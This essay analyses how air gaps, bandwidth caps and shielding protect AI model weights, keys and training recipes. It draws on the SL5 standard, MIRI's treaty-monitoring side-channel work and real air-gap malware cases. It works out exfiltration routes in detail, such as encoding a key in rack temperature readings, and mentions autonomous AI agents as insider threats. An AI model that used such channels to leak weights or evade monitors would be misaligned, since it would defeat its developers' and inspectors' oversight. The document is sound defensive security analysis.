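Most of the work on both methods is theoretical. Telcordia, a telecommunications research company, obtained a US patent on the password method (Di Crescenzo, Lipton and Walfish, *Method and System for Password Protocols in the Bounded Retrieval Mode*, 2013), but a patent doesn't show that anybody built the system. The login scheme that Bellare and Dai tested was a preliminary implementation. No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it protects weights with a big key or with incompressible encryption.

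## What does an air gap still protect?

An air gap makes it very hard to steal the weights in bulk, and it stops attackers who can't get a person, a device or a file into the building. It protects a key or a training recipe much less, because several routes out remain open and either secret is small enough to leak through any of them.

### What isolation removes and what it leaves

| Route for an attacker | After isolation |
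|---|---|
| Controlling malware over the internet | Closed |
| Copying files out over a fast connection | Closed |
| Logging in from outside with a stolen password | Closed |
| Staff and visitors who remember or write down secrets | Open |
| Drives and laptops that staff carry in and out | Open |
| Approved outputs, such as results and fault logs | Open |
| Radio waves, magnetic fields, sound, heat and power use | Open, but usually slow |

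An air gap stops an intruder from controlling malware in real time, a protection that is easy to underrate. In a connected network, an intruder can look through files, run into an obstacle and try something else, perhaps hundreds of times a day. Behind an air gap, the malware has to follow a plan its author wrote in advance or wait for new instructions on the next drive. If one drive goes in and out each week, ten rounds of instructions and replies take ten weeks.

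This obstacle is smaller if the malicious software can plan its own actions. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, counts autonomous AI agents among the insider threats to a data centre.

Approved outputs can include equipment readings as well as research results. Guo and Tomlinson describe small management processors on server motherboards that report temperature, power draw and fan speed. Suppose a site's cooling system has its own network, and an outside contractor receives one temperature reading per rack per minute. A program that makes one rack run slightly warmer or cooler could encode one bit in each reading and send a 256-bit key in a little over four hours, even though the computers would have no outside connection.

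### Two boundaries in the SL5 design

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* contains a detailed public plan for an isolated AI network. The plan is mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research. Such a company might earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it, so it could accept a network with no internet connection.

The outer boundary surrounds what the task force calls the SL5 Network, which developers use to build, train and run models for internal work. This network is air-gapped from all outside networks, but it may span the whole company, with encrypted links joining several data centres and even city offices.

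The Weight Enclaves inside it contain every machine that reads the protected weights directly. Each enclave stays within one building, and no network link may join two enclaves. Only signed code that has passed testing may run there. The rest of the network has looser rules, so that AI models can write and run experiments in confined environments before a person has fully reviewed the code. Researchers probably keep most of their training methods in this larger part.

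Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps the rate of outgoing data. The task force wants the cap to hold even if nobody notices the theft and every other defence fails. It also states that the cap relies on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to leave. If they aren't, the owner needs a different control.

The task force hasn't set a number for the cap. In the running example, sending out the 1 TB model under a cap of 250,000 bit/s would take a year. Each token takes 17 bits with the Llama vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The cap therefore allows about 14,700 tokens per second, enough for about 300 copies of a model writing 50 tokens per second each. A company that wanted 10,000 copies to work for the rest of its network would need 8.5 million bit/s, and an attacker who took over that whole stream could send out the weights in 11 days.

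The task force suggests several ways to reduce the data that leaves the enclave. The owner can strip out a model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, combine many results into one, or send out only the plan of an experiment for a less capable model outside to carry out.

None of this protects a key, which can get through a cap of 250,000 bit/s in a thousandth of a second. The task force presents the cap as protection for models and doesn't claim it protects anything smaller. But a key that has left an enclave is still inside the outer air gap, so the attacker needs a second way out.

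Transfers too large for the cap must go on encrypted drives. This is sensible for the weights, but each drive puts a copy of the ciphertext outside the enclave, where someone with a leaked key may be able to decrypt it. An owner who uses such drives should plan the cap and the protection of the keys together, because the drives make the keys more valuable to steal.

### Rules for the building

The task force takes its building rules from ICD 705, the US directive for rooms that hold secret intelligence material. Machines on the SL5 Network are kept in "Red Zones", where the walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. The rules ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones, and allow windows only where a safety code requires them. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and special power equipment stops an observer from working out what the machines are doing from the power line. Staff enter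 through interlocking double doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

Racks that process protected weights need their own shielding, which must reduce signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. This requirement doesn't cover the magnetic fields below 1 kHz that researchers have used to get data out of metal cages. The site relies on distance and on keeping receivers out to protect against those.

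An owner doesn't have to adopt all of ICD 705. The choice depends on whether the owner mainly fears theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, AI systems acting on their own, and theft of algorithmic secrets. The task force doesn't list which rules belong to which case, though some are easy to guess. Soundproofing protects what researchers say, which matters for a training method but not for a key that nobody knows. Radio shielding matters for a key even if only a few bits per second leak through it.

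Grouping weights and keys together is reasonable when planning doors and guards, since the weights and keys are on the same machines, but it is misleading for emissions, where the limit on leakage must be billions of times stricter for a key than for the weights.

A web copy of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, hosted outside the SL5 Task Force's site, lists its latest update as 4 June 2026. It is still version 0.1 and has 43 controls. The task force's *Security Architecture Overview* and *Prevent Exfiltration* use the same wording on the air gap and the cap as the March draft. Its *Open Questions* still includes the size of the cap, the amount of rack shielding, and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Another open question is whether certification by the owner's own security chief gives real assurance.

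### Why MIRI tolerates a few kilobits per second

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) gives a very different limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published the post on 29 May. It considers a future agreement between countries about what they may do with AI chips. Inspectors would attach monitors to a data centre's cables to check, for example, that it runs only declared models. The owner might try to send data around the monitors, so the inspectors need to limit every hidden route.

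MIRI would tolerate hidden leakage of several thousand bits per second, because doing so makes the defences much cheaper. Ordinary training across many machines needs far more bandwidth than that, and running a secret model across several machines would be barely practical. Moving a model in or out would also be slow. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters contains 560 billion bits, which would take about three and a half years to transfer at 5,000 bit/s.

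The limit suits this purpose and fails completely for secrecy:

| Transfer at 5,000 bit/s | Time |
|---|---:|
| 256-bit key | 0.05 seconds |
| 10 KB training recipe | 16 seconds |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 3.5 years |
| 1 TB example model | 51 years |

MIRI points out a second difference from ordinary security. A country that cheats on an agreement has to keep cheating for its secret work to be useful, and it loses if inspectors catch it even once, whereas a spy who wants a key needs to succeed only once and can accept being discovered a minute later.

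The same difference affects inspections. If someone has tampered with a share p of the devices, an inspector who checks n devices at random has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. If a country needs hidden transmitters in a fifth of its racks to run a useful secret network, checking ten racks gives an 89% chance of finding one. A spy who wants a key may need only one transmitter among 1,000 racks, and checking ten racks gives a 1% chance of finding it.

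MIRI bases its design on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which any channel can carry information:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth, or range of available frequencies, in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. An inspector can lower C by weakening the signal with metal and filters, or by adding noise with a jammer. Limiting a channel with a bandwidth of 1 GHz to 1,000 bit/s requires a signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or −62 decibels.

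Without such defences, even the weights may be less safe than most laboratory tests of covert channels suggest. MIRI cites a rate of 300,000 bit/s at very close range for BitJabber, which uses only a computer's ordinary memory chips. At that rate, leaking the 1 TB model would take about ten months. Hidden hardware can be much faster. In one experiment MIRI cites, ultrasound carried 17 million bit/s through 6 cm of steel, fast enough to leak the model in a little over five days. The ultrasound experiments used transmitters pressed against clean, flat metal, so these rates would be hard to reach in a working data centre. They still show that an air gap protects the weights only if someone also checks the building for hidden equipment.

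MIRI's example defence puts a metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, leaves air between the racks to stop vibrations, filters the power cables and jams radio signals. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks. Guards and inspections cost extra, and taking ten racks apart could destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and MIRI recommends building and attacking a prototype before anyone relies on the defence.

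The post does not cover magnetic and thermal channels because they are too slow to matter for its purpose. According to MIRI's figures, one of them carried 40 bit/s through a metal cage to a receiver 1.5 m away, which is fast enough to leak an encryption key in six seconds.

### A leakage budget for each asset

Applied to each secret in turn, Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion gives a leakage budget. To keep a secret of S bits from getting out completely within T seconds, the owner has to hold the leakage rate R, in bits per second, to:

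R < S / T

The periods in this table are assumptions, and an owner with different plans would choose others:

| Asset | Size in bits | Must stay secret for | Highest tolerable rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weights | 8 trillion | 5 years | 51,000 bit/s |
| Source tree | 16 million | 2 years | 1 bit every 4 seconds |
| Training recipe | 80,000 | 2 years | 1 bit every 13 minutes |
| One-sentence insight | 1,200 | 1 year | 1 bit every 7 hours |
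| Data key, with ciphertext outside | 256 | 5 years | 1 bit every 7 days |

The key has the same five-year period as the weights because it decrypts them. If an attacker cannot get the encrypted weights, the limit for the weights applies instead.

The real limits are stricter than those in the table. An attacker with enough computers can guess the last 80 bits of a 256-bit key, so the owner has to keep the total leak below 176 bits, which means less than one bit every ten days. That limit applies to all channels combined. If 100 machines hold the same key and malware on each sends a different part of it, each machine may leak only about one bit every three years.

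A low average leak rate isn't enough either, because one short burst can carry a whole key. Owners would do better to set the limit as a total number of bits, which the attacker may send at any time.

By the Shannon–Hartley formula, a 1 GHz channel would stay within the table's limit for a key only if the signal were nearly a quadrillion times weaker than the noise, a signal-to-noise ratio of about −150 decibels. That is 88 decibels lower than the ratio required to meet MIRI's limit of 1,000 bit/s. An engineer can measure whether an enclosure meets MIRI's limit, but nobody can realistically prove that a building full of computers leaks less than one bit a week.

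Bandwidth limits are therefore a practical defence for the weights and perhaps for a large code base. To protect a key or a short recipe, the owner has to rely mainly on keeping malicious code away from the secret or making sure that what leaks is useless.

### How attackers have crossed real air gaps

In December 2021 the security company ESET published *Jumping the Air Gap*, a review of malware built to attack isolated networks. It covered 17 sets of tools discovered over about 15 years, all designed for espionage. Every one used USB drives to move data across the gap. ESET found no case in which attackers used, or were suspected of using, sound or electromagnetic signals as a covert channel.

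Most of these tools relied on people's habit of carrying drives between connected and isolated computers. The malware infects a computer with an internet connection and copies itself to a drive plugged into it. When someone plugs the drive into the isolated computer, the malware infects that computer too and hides collected files on the drive. Once the drive is back in the first computer, that computer sends the files to the attacker. No one working for the attacker has to enter the building, although an insider can deliver the malware and retrieve the files in place of the connected computer.

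Later cases fit the same pattern. In 2023 Kaspersky, another security company, described malware that collected data from isolated industrial networks in Eastern Europe by infecting removable drives. In 2024 ESET reported that a group called GoldenJackal had attacked isolated systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus and at a European government organisation, using tools that also travelled on USB drives.

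People can do the same without malware. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US army intelligence analyst, copied the diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks later obtained from a military network with no internet connection onto a disc and carried it out. A terabyte drive also fits in a pocket, so an owner who doesn't control what staff carry loses much of the benefit of isolation, even for the weights.

States have also used hidden transmitters. In 1984 the US National Security Agency (NSA) found Soviet devices inside 16 electric typewriters at American diplomatic offices in the Soviet Union. The devices had been transmitting keystrokes by radio in short bursts for up to eight years. In January 2014 the *New York Times* reported that since at least 2008 the NSA had also used tiny radio transmitters, some hidden in USB plugs, to reach computers without an internet connection.

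These devices show that intelligence agencies will go to great trouble to get small amounts of information out of an isolated room, and that a hidden channel can go unnoticed for years. But they were purpose-built hardware that someone had to plant, so they don't show that spies have ever turned a computer's own memory or power supply into a transmitter, as researchers have in laboratories.

### What the missing cases can show

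The 17 cases give some evidence about how common covert channels are. If a fifth of all such tools used one, and researchers were equally likely to discover any tool, the chance of finding none among 17 would be 0.8^17, or about 2%. Under the same assumption about discovery, finding none rules out a share above roughly 16% at the 95% confidence level.

This calculation does not hold if tools with covert channels are harder to find. If researchers were ten times less likely to discover them, the same 17 cases would be compatible with covert channels in up to two-thirds of all tools. The factor of ten is invented, but some difference is likely. A USB drive can reach an investigator with the malware still on it, while a radio signal leaves nothing behind. Owners of highly secret networks also have little reason to share what they find.

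The victims also did not resemble a site built to the SL5 design. Attackers usually choose the easiest route, which at these sites was a USB drive. If a developer checks every drive and bans personal devices, the USB route becomes harder and a covert channel becomes relatively more attractive. Such a developer therefore can't use the past cases to estimate how often it will face a covert channel.

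Spending heavily on radio shielding makes more sense once a site has drives, visitors and new equipment under control. Every case in ESET's review involved an attack through drives, while there is no known case of the radio attacks that shielding is meant to stop.

### Is isolation worth its cost?

Supporters of isolation can argue that it makes attacks harder and riskier. A hacker abroad can attack thousands of connected companies at little personal risk. To reach an isolated cluster, an attacker needs a recruited employee, a tampered delivery or an infected drive that happens to get through, and anyone who comes within range with a receiver may be arrested. Most criminals and many states can't do this reliably. Those who can will probably find bulk theft slow, which gives the owner time to notice. Both benefits remain even though a key can leak in a second, because the attacker has to get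 in first.

Critics worry that air gaps create false assurance, and about their effect on research. An owner who trusts the gap may monitor activity inside it less carefully, and isolated machines often receive security updates late. Attacks through USB drives support this concern, since many of the victims presumably thought isolation protected them. But nobody has measured whether isolated organisations neglect their internal security, and an owner can avoid the mistake by treating each secret separately.

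The harm to research is easier to see. Nobody may write code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, so each repair must be tested and signed first. Meta's Llama training run stopped about eight times a day. If one stop in ten needed new code, and testing and signing added an hour each time, the run would lose about 3% of its time.

Training across several sites would suffer far more. Guo and Tomlinson explain that developers train this way when a single data centre can't supply enough power and cooling. Machines that train a model together normally exchange updates every few seconds, which the cap between enclaves makes impossible. The task force admits that such training may be infeasible. Its only suggestion, which it calls speculative, is to carry the updates between sites on drives once a day.

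Isolating systems that run finished models has similar drawbacks. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites that would meet SL5 with technology available today. The sites would use data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. A diode can stop an outside attacker from sending commands back through an output line, but the line that carries the model's answers can still carry a key out. RAND says limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make these sites unsuitable for general use, and it recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials.

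A rough calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that isolation slows a developer's research by 10%, or 1.2 months of progress a year, and that a successful theft would shorten its lead by eight months. Isolation is then worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 15 percentage points. A reduction that large seems doubtful for a training recipe that many employees remember, but it is plausible for weights that a foreign agency is actively trying to steal. The calculation leaves out the harm that others might suffer if a thief misused the model, which would justify a greater slowdown.

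The official American view puts less emphasis on isolation than the SL5 Task Force does. Guo and Tomlinson describe a data centre that answers requests from outside and exchanges data with other systems. They mention physical air gaps only as something owners "sometimes" need to keep training data clean and legally compliant. They add that some high-security sites can limit how fast data passes through their gateways. Their main principle is zero trust, which means the owner assumes intruders are already inside and checks every user, device and program at each request for access.

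That principle suits small secrets better than a boundary does, because it limits what an intruder can read after getting in. But the draft gives owners little help with emissions, since it leaves the building, the staff and the supply chain to a separate project. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 25 September 2026. Guo and Tomlinson say that AI data centres still have no established security standards.
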